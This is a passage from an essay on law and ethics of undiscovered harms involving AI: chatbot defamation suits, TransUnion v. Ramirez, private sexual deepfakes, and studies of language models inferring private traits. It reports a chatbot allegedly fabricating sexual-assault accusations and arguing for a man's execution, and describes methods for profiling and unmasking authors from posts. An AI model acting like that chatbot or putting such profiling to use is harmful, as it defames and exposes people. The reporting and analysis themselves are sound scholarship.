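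Claims Journal reports that on July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit over Google's Bard chatbot. He alleges that Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault, linked him to a white supremacist and offered arguments for executing him. Adams was ruling on Google's early motion to dismiss, a stage when courts generally assume that a plaintiff's factual claims are true, so she did not decide whether Bard defamed him. She also declined to rule out Starbuck's theory that Google had deliberately biased the model against him, which he based partly on what the chatbot had told him about itself. The ruling in Walters's case came at a later stage, after both sides had gathered evidence, so the two rulings are compatible.

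The threshold is higher in England and Wales, where since the start of 2014 a defamation claimant has had to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Nataly Tedone, a lawyer writing for the media-law blog Inforrm, thinks a claimant would struggle to meet this test if only one person saw the statement and didn't believe it. Because this test also concerns reputation, a claimant could in principle suffer serious harm without noticing.

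| Tort | Must the victim be aware? | Must anyone else see anything? | What must the victim prove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive battery | No | No | An intentional touching without consent that offends a reasonable sense of dignity |
| Assault | Yes, at the time | No | An intentional act that made her expect an immediate harmful or offensive touching |
| False imprisonment | Yes, unless the confinement harmed her (in England, no) | No | An intentional and complete confinement |
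| Intrusion | No | No | Intentional prying into private matters that is highly offensive to a reasonable person |
| Disclosure of private facts | No | Yes, the public or many people | Highly offensive publicity with no legitimate public interest |
| False light | No | Yes, the public or many people | A highly offensive false impression that the publisher knew was false or was reckless about |
| Appropriation | No | Unsettled for purely private use | Use of her name or likeness for the defendant's own use or benefit |
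| Defamation | No | Yes, at least one person who understands it | A false statement that tends to harm reputation, and at least negligence |

### Files that nobody had sent

The American case closest to a secret AI profile is the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold a product that warned businesses when a customer might be on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people who shared a name with somebody on the list. In 2011 a California dealership refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a Nissan because his name was on a "terrorist list", so his wife bought the car in her own name.

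Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. A federal law requires credit reporting companies to use reasonable procedures to keep files accurate and allows people to sue even if they cannot prove a loss. A jury awarded each person $984.22 under that law and $6,353.08 as punishment, more than $60 million in all. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million. TransUnion had sent reports with the alerts to potential creditors for only 1,853 of them during the seven months the case covered. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that those 1,853 could sue over the inaccurate files and the other 6,332 could not.

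The majority applied the rule that a person may sue in federal court only if she has suffered a concrete harm, meaning a real injury of a kind American courts have traditionally recognised. Justice Kavanaugh found that sending a misleading alert to a business resembled defamation, but keeping one in a database resembled writing a defamatory letter and leaving it in a desk drawer. The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had shown the alerts to its own employees and to the companies that printed its letters. The Court replied that they had raised this too late, and that defamation generally requires proof that somebody read the document.

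The 6,332 also argued that their files could have been disclosed at any time. Kavanaugh compared them with a woman who drives home ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely, who was in danger but has no claim for damages. He left open whether someone who knew about such a risk could claim for the distress it caused. But the 6,332 hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts, and he remarked that many of them would first learn of their supposed injury when a cheque arrived.

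Although this sounds like the experience requirement, the majority did not apply it to the 1,853. There was no evidence about what had happened to any of them except Ramirez. Some may have had no difficulty with credit and never known that a lender had read the alert. The Court still had "no trouble" finding that they had suffered concrete harm, because sending the report was enough. It also listed intrusion among the harms that can count, although a victim of intrusion may notice nothing. The majority asked whether the injury resembled a traditional one, and the injury from a false statement that nobody else had read did not.

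Justice Thomas dissented, joined by Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. He argued that courts had long distinguished duties owed to the whole community from duties owed to a particular person. Someone suing over a breach of a duty to the community had to show damage, but someone suing over a violation of a private right, such as the right to keep trespassers off one's land, did not. The First Congress let copyright holders sue without proving they had lost money. Since TransUnion owed each person reasonable care over that person's own file, Thomas thought each of the 8,185 could sue. His distinction is close to the one philosophers draw between doing wrong and wronging somebody.

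Thomas also thought the risk was serious, because TransUnion had sent out nearly a quarter of the files in only seven months. In a separate dissent, Kagan asked why it was speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell one. She would still require a real harm or a risk of one, but would usually defer to Congress on what qualifies.

The decision leaves the question of whether TransUnion wronged the 6,332 largely open. The Court ruled on standing, which determines who may sue in federal court, so it did not find that their complaint was mistaken. The parties had assumed that TransUnion broke the law in all 8,185 files, and the Court took no position on that. State courts do not have to follow the same rule, and Thomas pointed out that people like the 6,332 might still be able to sue there.

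### Cases A to D under these rules

In case A, the man did not touch the woman or put her in fear. Intrusion doesn't fit well either, because he used pictures that she had posted and learned nothing private about her. Nobody else saw the result, which excludes disclosure, false light and defamation. The remaining possible claim is appropriation, which would depend on whether a court accepted private pleasure as a benefit.

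Case B is the strongest of the four for defamation, and the result depends partly on why the reader didn't believe the accusation. If any sensible reader would have treated it as a machine's mistake, the claim fails under the Georgia court's reasoning. If the reader rejected it only because he had known the man for thirty years, the statement could still tend to damage a reputation, and the man might have a small claim under American rules if he could prove fault. In either version, it wouldn't matter that the man never learned of the accusation. A false light claim would fail because only one person read the accusation.

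The woman in case C is in nearly the same position as the 6,332. Nobody has read the guess about her illness, so it can't be defamation or disclosure, and a federal court would probably dismiss her case even if Congress had given her a right to sue. An intrusion claim is doubtful when the model used only public posts. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), an Illinois appeal court rejected claims by cardholders whose spending the company had analysed to sort them into marketing lists. It found no intrusion, because the cardholders had given the company the information by using their cards, and no appropriation, because one person's name had little value apart from the list. The woman in case C has shared her information even more openly, although she never posted about the illness. Some countries have data-protection laws that do not depend on these torts and may give her more protection.

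Case D could plausibly count as appropriation, since the firm uses an imitation of a particular employee for its own business. But a simulation built from personnel records and test results may contain neither her face nor her name, and the firm doesn't trade on her reputation with anyone. The simulation could be defamatory if, for example, it falsely portrays her as planning to steal from the firm and the managers believe it. American courts disagree about whether a statement that stays inside a company has reached a third party. The majority in *TransUnion* cited decisions holding that it has not, and Thomas cited others holding that it has, including one in which dictating a letter to a stenographer was enough.

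### Time limits that start at discovery

Legal claims expire, but for many secret wrongs the time limit starts only when the victim finds out or reasonably should have. Courts and legislatures adopted these discovery rules mainly out of fairness, because otherwise a wrongdoer could escape liability by keeping quiet for long enough. In 1975, for example, the Illinois Supreme Court applied a discovery rule to a defamation claim over a credit report that Dun & Bradstreet had circulated to its customers in confidence.

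These rules imply that the wrong happens before the victim discovers it. If an act became wrong only when the victim learned of it, the ordinary time limit would start that day anyway, and nobody would need a special rule. Lawyers sometimes say that a claim "accrues" at discovery, but accrual fixes when the time limit starts, not when the wrong happened. A judge deciding whether the defamatory report was false or careless would look at the day the company sent it.

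*TRW Inc. v. Andrews* (2001) concerned whether the time limit for suing runs from a violation or from its discovery. A receptionist at a doctor's office copied Adelaide Andrews's personal details and used them to apply for credit. TRW, another credit reporting company, sent out reports about Andrews four times between July 1994 and January 1995. She learned of this in May 1995 and sued in October 1996. The Supreme Court held that the two-year limit then in force ran from each violation, so her claims over the first two reports were too late. Congress changed the law in 2003. People now have two years from discovering a violation, but never more than five years from the violation itself.

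That outer limit means that a person can lose a claim before she knows she has it, which makes sense only if the violation was complete without her knowledge. The limit doesn't settle whether an undiscovered violation harms her or only wrongs her. Discovery rules also apply when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, which plainly damages her body before she finds out.

A person who never finds out about a wrong will almost never be a plaintiff, so time limits that start at discovery have little bearing on lawsuits over acts that stay secret forever. The exception is a class action like *TransUnion*, in which one person sues for thousands of others who may not know that they have a complaint. But it would be odd to conclude that the wrong itself depends on discovery. A landlord who hid a microphone in a bedroom would then have wronged his tenants on the day he installed it if they found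 it ten years later, but not if the house burned down before they found it.

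## Sexual images made and kept in private

Appropriation is the only tort that might cover the man in case A, and a court would have to extend it to do so. Philosophers have discussed his case in far more detail. Much of their discussion starts from a comparison Öhman designed the case to raise, between generating the picture and imagining the same scene. Few people think an ordinary sexual daydream about a real person is wrong, so anyone who condemns the picture has to explain what the software adds.

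### The picture and the fantasy

Öhman calls the problem "the pervert's dilemma". It consists of three claims that each look plausible but can't all be true. (A deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has altered or generated so that a real person appears to do or say something she didn't.)

1. Making a sexual deepfake of someone without her consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without her consent is normally permissible.
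3. If she can never find out and nobody else can ever receive the deepfake, no morally relevant difference separates it from the fantasy.

Öhman considers several differences between the picture and a fantasy and finds them all too weak. The man may have put more work into the picture, but effort doesn't make a fantasy wrong, and using a generator takes hardly any. The picture exists as a file, but people worry about a file mainly because others might see it, which the case rules out. He accepts that some fantasies may be wrong because of their content, for example if they cultivate a wish to rape, so the dilemma concerns only ordinary ones.

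His solution uses what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls levels of abstraction, which means settling which facts matter before comparing two things. A hospital that has become a school is still the same building to someone who wants directions, but not to someone who wants a doctor. If we consider only one man and one woman, Öhman finds no relevant difference between the picture and the fantasy. But sexual deepfakes are also a practice in which men mostly make sexual images of women, and he thinks the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects. He doesn't think sexual fantasies are gendered in this way. So the practice can be wrong even though no single video makes the difference, just as no single grain turns sand into a heap. He uses the same reasoning to explain why a sexual deepfake of the actress Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush.

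He is right that the practice is lopsided by gender. Le and Döring (2026), in *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography*, analysed 134 Reddit posts about specific cases. Women were 85.8 percent of the victims, and men were 81.3 percent of those who made the images, shared them or threatened to.

But Öhman's solution does very little to explain why the woman in case A has a complaint of her own. If the practice is wrong because of what it does to women, she has the same complaint as any other woman, including one whose face the man has never seen. Kirkpatrick adds that a rich, white, heterosexual man would also seem to have a complaint if someone secretly made a sexual deepfake of him, and gender inequality can't explain that.

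The philosopher John Danaher raises further doubts in *Deepfakes and Sexual Fantasies* (2020). Whether deepfakes oppress women depends on how people share them and use them as weapons, so Öhman's explanation is weakest when nobody can share the picture. One reply is that a man who pays a "nudify" service, which turns ordinary photographs into fake nudes, helps keep it running for customers who do share. That seems to be a real contribution to the practice, but he would not make it if he ran free software on his own computer.

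Another difficult case is Öhman's example of a man who makes realistic sexual drawings of women he has seen during the day and then destroys them. Öhman says that whether this is wrong depends on the cultural role of such drawings, and that he knows of no common practice of using them to oppress women. Danaher thinks this is too quick, because Öhman's argument resembles a familiar feminist objection to pornography in general, which could also apply to drawings if men make them out of the same attitudes.

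Danaher also notes that case A involves a hypothetical technology, since people can copy and steal real files. He isn't sure he would still object much if all the harms were removed. This is a fair warning to anyone who wants to base a law on the case. But many real files must go unseen by anyone except their makers, and it makes sense to ask whether those makers have wronged anybody or have only risked a leak that never happened.

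### Tampering, domination and consent

Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argued in 2023 that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, which is roughly who they are in the eyes of those around them. They base this right on each person's interest in shaping her own relationships. Posting a sexual deepfake violates this right, and the violation is worse when the video is so lifelike that viewers find it hard to doubt. But an image that nobody else sees doesn't affect the woman's social identity. As Kirkpatrick reports, Story and Jenkins conclude that a person who makes such images for his own use and keeps them secure doesn't obviously do anything inherently wrong.

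They are still uneasy about it. A man who spends months with sexual pictures of a colleague may start to treat her differently, which gives him a reason not to make them. But a long-running fantasy could have the same effect, and tampering, as they understand it, has to be intentional. In case A, nothing later happens to the woman as a result of the picture, so the question doesn't arise.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, describe sexual deepfakes as "virtual domination", an extreme form of objectification aimed at particular women. On the Reddit forum where the videos first spread, users casually asked for named actresses in particular sex acts. These users swapped videos with each other, but much of Rini and Cohen's concern is about the power to make a particular woman's image do whatever the user wants, which the man in case A also has.

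Someone who merely fantasises has this control too, because he can generally decide what the imagined person does. Rini and Cohen would need to explain why a man dominates a woman by making sexual images of her but not by fantasising about her. They could say that the technology uses real pictures of her, but then the use of those pictures would explain much of the wrong, and domination would explain less of it.

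Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, asks what complaint the person in a sexual image has against whoever made it. She begins with ordinary photography, where permission to do something is separate from permission to record it. It is a crime, for example, to photograph a witness giving evidence in an English court. An owner who uses a hidden camera to film a couple having sex in a flat they rent does wrong, even though the couple do not. Benn concludes that making a sexual image of people requires their consent to the image as well as to the sex.

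Benn then has to show that a deepfake is an image *of* the woman. She thinks an image can be of someone by looking like her or by deriving from a photograph of her, which Benn calls a material connection. Resemblance isn't enough by itself. In an example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a line that looks like Winston Churchill, but it hasn't drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him. Resemblance isn't necessary either, since a photograph of a woman's feet is a photograph of her even if nobody could tell. Editing doesn't break the material connection. Victorian studios routinely removed wrinkles and slimmed waists, and phones now apply filters before there is any original to compare. Benn admits that the connection can become too thin, for instance if one pixel from a photograph supplies a skin colour.

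The remaining step is from an innocent picture to a pornographic one. Michael Rea noticed that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe would be pornography if it appeared in Hustler, although it wasn't when it appeared in Life. On his definition, roughly, something is pornography if it is reasonable to expect most of its intended audience to use it as pornography. In case A the intended audience is one man, who will use the picture that way. So on Benn's view he needed the woman's consent, and he wrongs her by going ahead without it, whether or not he harms her. The fact that she posted the photographs herself doesn't excuse him. Benn doubts that clicking "accept" on a website's terms counts as real consent, and thinks people can't give open-ended consent to sexual images.

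Much of this depends on the hidden camera, which records something the couple really did and wanted to keep to themselves. Benn agrees that a deepfake exposes nothing like that, so she rejects privacy as the explanation of what is wrong with it. But a sceptic can say that the couple's consent matters because of what the camera exposes, and can therefore condemn the owner of the flat while denying that the man in case A needed anyone's permission.

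It is also unclear how far Benn's rule extends. She says that putting a picture from a nudist beach on a hard-core website turns it into pornography, which requires the consent of the person pictured. Suppose a man keeps an unaltered copy of a colleague's holiday snapshot in a folder of pornography on his laptop. He has changed its context in much the same way, though only for himself, so he would seem to need her consent too. Some readers will accept that result. But most people would permit him to look at the snapshot where she posted it and fantasise, and moving the file into a folder seems a small thing to turn a permissible act into a wrong against her.

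Many deepfakes put one woman's face on another woman's body. The debate usually overlooks the performer whose body is used, but Benn's account would presumably give her a complaint too, because she has a material connection to the result even if nobody could recognise her. An image generator trained on millions of pictures may not borrow from any one performer, which would make its images more like the single-pixel case.

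### Depicting someone and simulating her

Kirkpatrick agrees that the man wrongs the woman, but thinks the wrong lies in how he made the picture. Kirkpatrick bases a right against algorithmic conscription on what he calls an interest in authorship. People show themselves to the world through their faces and voices, and each person has an interest in being the only source of the performances that appear under her identity.

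Kirkpatrick supports this with the case of someone who films a body double re-enacting one of a pornographic actor's published scenes, frame by frame, and then uses AI to add the actor's face. The video gives the public no new or false information about what the actor does. It still seems to wrong the actor, and it is hard to explain why on Story and Jenkins's account. Kirkpatrick compares it to forging a cheque. If B steals A's chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for exactly the £50 that A owes him, B wrongs A even though the amount is right, because only A was entitled to authorise the payment.

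The comparison is less helpful in case A. B also stole a chequebook, which is wrong whatever he writes in it, and a forged signature matters because banks act on signatures. If someone practised a friend's signature on scrap paper and then burned the paper, it would be hard to say that he had wronged her, though he had written her signature without permission. A sexual image that nobody else can ever see is in some ways more like the practice signature than the forged cheque.

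Kirkpatrick recognizes that a right over every use of one's image would be far too broad. He discusses four uses that seem to wrong nobody, and explains them by distinguishing depiction, in which a person interprets someone through his own skill and perception, from simulation, in which he feeds her features into a system that produces a new performance. Comparing each of his cases with a version that uses AI is useful.

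| Kirkpatrick's case | Why he permits it | A version with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Haircut: a customer shows a stylist a stranger's photograph | The customer only refers to the stranger's appearance | An app copies the stranger's hair onto the customer's own face |
| Oil painting: a hobbyist paints a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph | The painter interprets the celebrity through his own work | A generator turns the same photograph into a portrait in oils |
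| Satire: an animator draws a crude, embarrassing cartoon of a politician | The cartoon is a comment on the politician and doesn't pass for his own act | A generator makes the same cartoon from news photographs |
| Yearbook: someone looks at a yearbook photograph and has a sexual fantasy | The photograph only prompts a private thought | A generator makes a picture of what he imagined |

The AI version of the yearbook case is roughly case A. The AI versions of the other three seem nearly as harmless as the originals, although each processes a stranger's features without permission. Kirkpatrick could reply that a haircut, a portrait in oils or a cartoon doesn't present itself as something the subject did, so none of them conscripts her as the author of an act. That sounds right, but it means the algorithm matters less than he suggests, and the realism of the result and what it shows her doing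 matter more.

Once realism matters, it is no longer clear that painters do nothing wrong. A very skilled hobbyist might paint a photorealistic sexual scene of his colleague and hide the canvas in the attic. He has done all the work himself, so his painting is a depiction and doesn't violate the right against conscription. But many people who object to the picture in case A would presumably object to the painting almost as much, in which case their objection isn't to conscription.

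Kirkpatrick distinguishes the picture in case A from a fantasy because it is an object outside the man's mind, and from a painting because an algorithm processed the woman's features. Neither feature makes an act wrong by itself, since paintings are objects too and the hairstyle app also uses an algorithm. So the argument depends heavily on the idea that the man has usurped her place as the author of her acts. But he is the only person who will ever see the picture, and he knows she did none of what it shows.

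Kirkpatrick replies that the wrong doesn't depend on deceiving anyone, just as a forgery is still a forgery even if the bank spots it. Readers who already feel that the woman has a complaint may find that this describes it well. He accepts that his account won't persuade everyone, and that people agree far less about private deepfakes than about undetected rape. He offers it as an explanation for those who already think the act is wrong.

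### The case for leaving private images alone

Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues that nobody should be able to sue over a sexual deepfake that its maker keeps for his own use. He would, however, let victims sue people who distribute, host or view these images, in many cases even when everyone can tell they are fake. He explains how a false picture can invade privacy by comparing information to genes. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it, and in the same way a person's naked body is private whether or not a picture shows it accurately.

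But Keren-Paz finds it far from clear that privately making a sexual picture of someone crosses any boundary of hers. Someone who hacks a phone or takes a photograph up a skirt crosses a physical boundary, while someone who undresses a colleague in his mind doesn't. Making a picture of her falls in between, because the picture physically exists. He also sees strong reasons against prohibiting it. Fantasies are among the most private things people have, and a law against giving them form would be oppressive and a kind of censorship. He points out that fantasies already have a physical side when people masturbate, and most people don't think this gives the person they imagine a complaint. In his view, the wrong begins when the man tells her or somebody else about the picture.

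Keren-Paz accepts that a person can be wronged without knowing it. He says that a man who assaults an unconscious woman certainly wrongs her, even though much or all of the harm comes when she learns of it. So he and Benn disagree mainly about where a woman's boundaries lie. Keren-Paz draws them around her body, her devices and the places where she can expect not to be watched, while Benn also includes sexual images of her, even false ones. Each would have to defend those boundaries before using them to argue that a man who makes such images in private does or doesn't cross them, because otherwise the argument would be circular.

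Keren-Paz's position is in some tension with his view that a person who views a fake intimate image without authority breaches the subject's privacy. Suppose the man's brother finds the file and opens it. The brother has apparently intruded on the woman by looking once, while the man who made the picture and looks at it every night has not. Keren-Paz can reply that the image has now reached someone else, whereas the man was keeping his own idea to himself. That is a real difference, but the woman might reasonably object to both men looking at her in this way.

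Keren-Paz adds two qualifications. If the picture gets out, the man should be liable for the damage even if he was careful and a thief was to blame, much as English law has made people pay when water escapes from their reservoirs. And if the woman learns that the picture exists, he sees good reasons to let her sue, even if nobody ever shared it. This would be awkward, since a man who confessed might owe her money while one who kept quiet would owe nothing.

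Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak, whom Keren-Paz cites as opponents, believe that creating sexual deepfakes is harmful and wrong and should be a crime whether or not the victim knows. Creating them is now an offence in England and Wales.

### Why a sexual image seems worse

Some of the reaction to case A clearly has to do with sex. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, gives an example in which Alex posts a sexual deepfake of Bella, and Charlie posts a non-sexual deepfake of Diane, perhaps eating an apple. Neither woman consented, but nearly everyone will think Alex has behaved worse, so something about sex must explain the difference.

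Räsänen thinks it is inconsistent to see nothing wrong with OnlyFans, a site where people sell sexual pictures and videos of themselves, while thinking sexual deepfakes are especially wrong. If sex is special because it should be a private expression of love, then selling it to strangers violates that ideal too. If sex isn't special, a sexual deepfake should be no worse than a video of someone eating an apple. He adapts the argument from David Benatar, who argued in 2002 that people who accept casual sex can't fully explain why rape is so wrong. Räsänen doesn't say which view to give up.

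Because Alex and Charlie both post their videos, a critic can say that the sexual one does more damage to its subject's reputation. Räsänen answers with an imaginary society so racist that a deepfake of two people of different races talking would ruin them. He doubts that making this video would be worse than making one of two people of the same race, since the fault lies with the racists. The critic can't appeal to reputation in private cases, where neither video can damage it. If a man makes two secret deepfakes of his colleague, one sexual and one of her eating an apple, most people who object to case A will still find the sexual one much worse.

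This is awkward for Kirkpatrick's account, because the man has conscripted her face equally in both cases. Benn's account has less difficulty because her rule applies specifically to sexual images, but she says little about why sex creates a special demand for consent.

Fiona Woollard answers Benatar by arguing that rape is worse than other kinds of coercion because sexual autonomy matters more than other kinds of autonomy. Räsänen replies that it could matter more only if sex is special, which again counts against OnlyFans. This seems too quick, because "special" can mean either that sex ought to stay private or that it is especially important for each person to make her own decisions about it. Diaries are special in the second way. A novelist may publish her own diary, but a guest who publishes it without asking wrongs her far more seriously than if he had published her shopping list. Her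 willingness to sell it doesn't show that diaries are unimportant. If sexual images are like diaries, someone who sells her own on OnlyFans is exercising the control that the maker of a deepfake ignores.

If both deepfakes need the woman's permission, the diary comparison helps explain why the sexual one is worse than the one with the apple. But it doesn't show that they need her permission. A man who has a sexual fantasy about her hasn't asked her either, and the importance of sexual decisions would, if anything, make his fantasy look worse too.

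### Surveys on making and sharing

Öhman says most people would think the man in case A does something wrong, but he admits in a footnote that he has no data. To test his claim properly, a survey would have to describe an image of someone who can never find out about it, say that only its maker will ever see it, and ask only whether making it is wrong. It should also ask the same people about the equivalent fantasy. Existing surveys do only part of this.

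According to Keren-Paz, Americans surveyed by Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace in a study published in 2021 considered sexual deepfakes as harmful as real intimate images shared without consent, and slightly more blameworthy. They still condemned deepfakes labeled as fake, so they weren't objecting only to deception. But they were judging people who had created and posted the videos, so their answers are little evidence of how they would judge someone who keeps one to himself.

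Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in 2023, with at least 1,600 in each. One question, which concerned only the making of a video, asked whether people agreed that nobody should get upset if someone creates a digitally altered video of them, such as fake pornography, without permission. Keren-Paz reports a general feeling that people should get upset. But a person can only be upset about a video she has heard of, so the question doesn't cover a case like A. Gardner and Shute would say that if her anger is reasonable, the man must already have wronged her before she found out. Keren-Paz could say that she is reacting to the news, which is the part he objects to.

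*Violation of my body* (2024), a survey by Brigham and colleagues, comes closest to case A. They asked 315 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific, about 18 scenarios in which someone makes a deepfake of the respondent without consent. The instructions told respondents to assume they didn't know about the video. Respondents rated creating it separately from sharing it privately, sharing it publicly, passing it on and seeking it out. They strongly opposed creating such videos and opposed sharing them even more, especially when the videos showed a sexual act.

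These people objected to the making even when they imagined not knowing about it, which gives some support to Öhman's view that the private picture is wrong. But someone who doesn't know about a video could still find out, and the respondents may well have been thinking about leaks, particularly as the same questionnaire asked them about sharing. The results would therefore also fit the view that the picture is dangerous to keep. The sample was small and came from one country, and the researchers didn't ask about fantasies.

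Some respondents were more tolerant of people who seek out such videos than of people who make them. A person who seeks out a sexual deepfake presumably wants much the same thing as the man in case A. If respondents mainly objected to someone taking sexual pleasure in a false image of them, they should have found seeking one out about as bad as making one. Benn and Kirkpatrick can explain the difference more easily because they object to making such images. Another possible explanation is that someone else has already done the damage when a person looks for a video.

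Earlier work by Fido and colleagues, which *Violation of my body* also discusses, found that people thought a deepfake did more harm when its maker shared it than when he kept it for his own sexual gratification. This finding is about perceived harm, so it leaves open how wrong they thought the private use was.

Other people sometimes discover sexual images that were meant to stay private. Of the Reddit posts that Le and Döring studied, 45.5 percent came from bystanders, who included people whose partners had secretly made sexual deepfakes of others they knew. A partner who finds the images can be badly shaken, while the woman pictured still doesn't know they exist. The posts can't show how often images are discovered, because a collection that nobody finds will only appear on Reddit if its maker writes about it, as some did out of guilt or excitement.

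Statistics on victims have a similar gap. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024) cites a 2022 survey by Flynn and colleagues in which 14.1 percent of respondents had experienced abuse involving deepfakes or other digitally altered images. Of all respondents, 11.3 percent said that someone had created such images of them without consent, 10.4 percent that someone had distributed them, and 10.1 percent that someone had threatened to. At least a few respondents therefore knew of an image that, as far as they were aware, nobody had distributed. But respondents can report only the images they know about, so the woman in case A would honestly answer that this had never happened to her.

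## Undisclosed profiles and simulations of living people

A survey of victims would also miss the people in cases C and D. The woman in case C doesn't know that a company's file contains a guess about her illness, and the employee in case D doesn't know that her managers questioned an imitation of her. Neither case involves sex or a lifelike picture, so the arguments about case A apply only in part.

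### How a model infers what nobody wrote

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research in which a blogger complains about waiting to make a hook turn on the way to work and about the price of "34d", and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the writer is a woman of 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne, although she never states her age, sex or city. Hook turns are a well-known oddity of driving in Melbourne, 34D is a bra size, and *Twin Peaks* first aired in 1990 and 1991. The model can combine these clues because its training text covered all three.

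In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model could infer personal traits from real people's Reddit comments. From an existing collection called PANDORA, they selected 93,591 comments by 208 users whose profile tags gave their age or sex, leaving out comments that directly disclosed those facts. Their system uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to pick out details from each comment, such as a university deadline or a worry about rent, and link them in a network where each detail points back to its comment. For each trait, the system retrieves the relevant part of the network, and the model makes a guess and cites its evidence. It got 80.8 percent of ages and 88.5 percent of sexes right. These figures are a little generous, because an age range counted as correct if it contained the real age, and random guessing would get sex right about half the time.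 On invented users, where the system guessed eight traits including income and occupation, it was right 86.7 percent of the time.

The evidence for a guess usually came from very few comments. For age, the median was 2.6 percent of a user's comments, or about 12 for someone with 450, roughly the average. When the model saw only the cited comments, it still recovered the trait 51.9 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the same number of random ones. So a user who wanted to hide her age might only have to delete about a dozen comments, but she would have to identify them first.

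Illness is harder to infer than age, and feelings are harder still. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, asked 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts to donate their private Instagram messages, about 2.4 million in all. Ten models then predicted how each teenager had answered eight questionnaires. The models were better at predicting experiences visible in the messages, such as bullying and discrimination, than how the teenagers saw their own lives. For example, they often predicted that a teenager felt supported because her friends sent kind messages, when she had reported that she didn't. Some predictions were close to the real scores but didn't show which teenagers were struggling more. If most people score between 4 and 6 on a scale, a model that guesses 5 for everyone will usually be close without distinguishing one person from another.

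Leaving out names doesn't reliably prevent a guess from being linked to a particular person. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and the model had no web access or list of candidates. It named the right reviewer 55 percent of the time. The method works only for people whose writing was probably in the model's training data, so someone who has posted very little is much safer.

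Inferences can also be about people who shared nothing. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), 8.5 percent of the inferences a model drew from users' phone data were about medical conditions. One inference, which the participant rated as accurate, was that the user or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition. That child could have a file like the one in case C before she is old enough to post anything.

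### Whether a belief can wrong someone

The company in case C hasn't told anyone about the woman's illness or acted on it. If it has wronged her, perhaps it did so merely by forming a belief about her. Philosophers call this doxastic wronging, from the Greek word for belief. Basu and Schroeder (2018) set three conditions for it in *Doxastic Wronging*. The wrong must be done to a particular person. It must lie in the belief itself, not in anything the believer does before or after forming it. It must come from the content of the belief, not its effects.

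In Basu and Schroeder's main example, a recovering alcoholic has been sober for eight months. Someone spills wine on his sleeve at a reception, and his wife smells it when he comes home and concludes that he has been drinking. He feels wounded, even though he can see why she thinks so. Basu and Schroeder ask what he would want her to apologise for. She could apologise for not asking first or for letting her suspicion show, but either apology would seem insincere if she still thought he had been drinking. They conclude that he wants an apology for the belief itself.

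A common objection to the idea that beliefs can wrong people is that we don't choose our beliefs. Someone who sees rain can't decide to believe that it is dry. Basu and Schroeder compare beliefs, as this objection describes them, to tornados, which destroy houses without wronging anyone. They think the objection fails for people, partly because people may have some control over their beliefs without choosing them. The objection barely applies to the company in case C, because its engineers can decide whether the system makes guesses about health at all.

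Enoch and Spectre raise a better objection in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*. Suppose the wife in the example goes from thinking it 10 percent likely that her husband has been drinking to thinking it 80 percent likely, without believing it outright. He would presumably feel wounded in much the same way as if she did believe it. Basu and Schroeder hold that a belief that wrongs someone is always also unjustified. In this case, so much is at stake in a marriage that the wife needs stronger evidence than usual before she settles on the belief. But it is hard to see why she would be unjustified in becoming more suspicious when she smells wine. If the husband has the same complaint in both versions, their account explains it only in the version where she believes he has been drinking.

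A bolder view is that the wife owes it to her husband not to believe he has been drinking, however good the evidence. Enoch and Spectre think she would then have to tell herself that the evidence shows he has been drinking but she refuses to believe it, which is close to nonsense. They conclude that any wrong lies in something related to the belief, such as failing to hear him out. They accept that other people's beliefs about a person may be part of how well her life goes. So on their view, a secret suspicion could harm the husband without wronging him, the reverse of a bare wronging.

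*Belief, blame, and inquiry* (2023) defends doxastic wronging, the idea that a belief about someone can itself wrong them, by distinguishing believing something from thinking it likely. Someone who forms a belief stops inquiring, while someone who is 80 percent confident can keep looking. If a wife has made up her mind about her husband, he can no longer expect her to hear his side. That seems a real difference, though he might reply that her being 80 percent confident is bad enough.

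### Whether a stored guess is a belief

Nobody has opened the woman's file, so no human believes what is in it. Whether the model believed the guess when producing it is disputed, and the model may no longer exist. The file is a record, like a notebook entry.

The reasons philosophers give for thinking that beliefs can wrong people mostly don't apply to such a record. Basu (2020), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, bases doxastic wronging on the part beliefs play in relationships. The woman may have no relationship with the company beyond having posted something on a website. Schroeder (2018), in *When Beliefs Wrong*, thinks a father wrongs his daughter by doubting that she can succeed as an engineer, even though he hides his doubt very well. This is close to a sealed case, but the father's doubt is part of how he sees her whenever they talk, while the file doesn't affect how anyone sees the woman.

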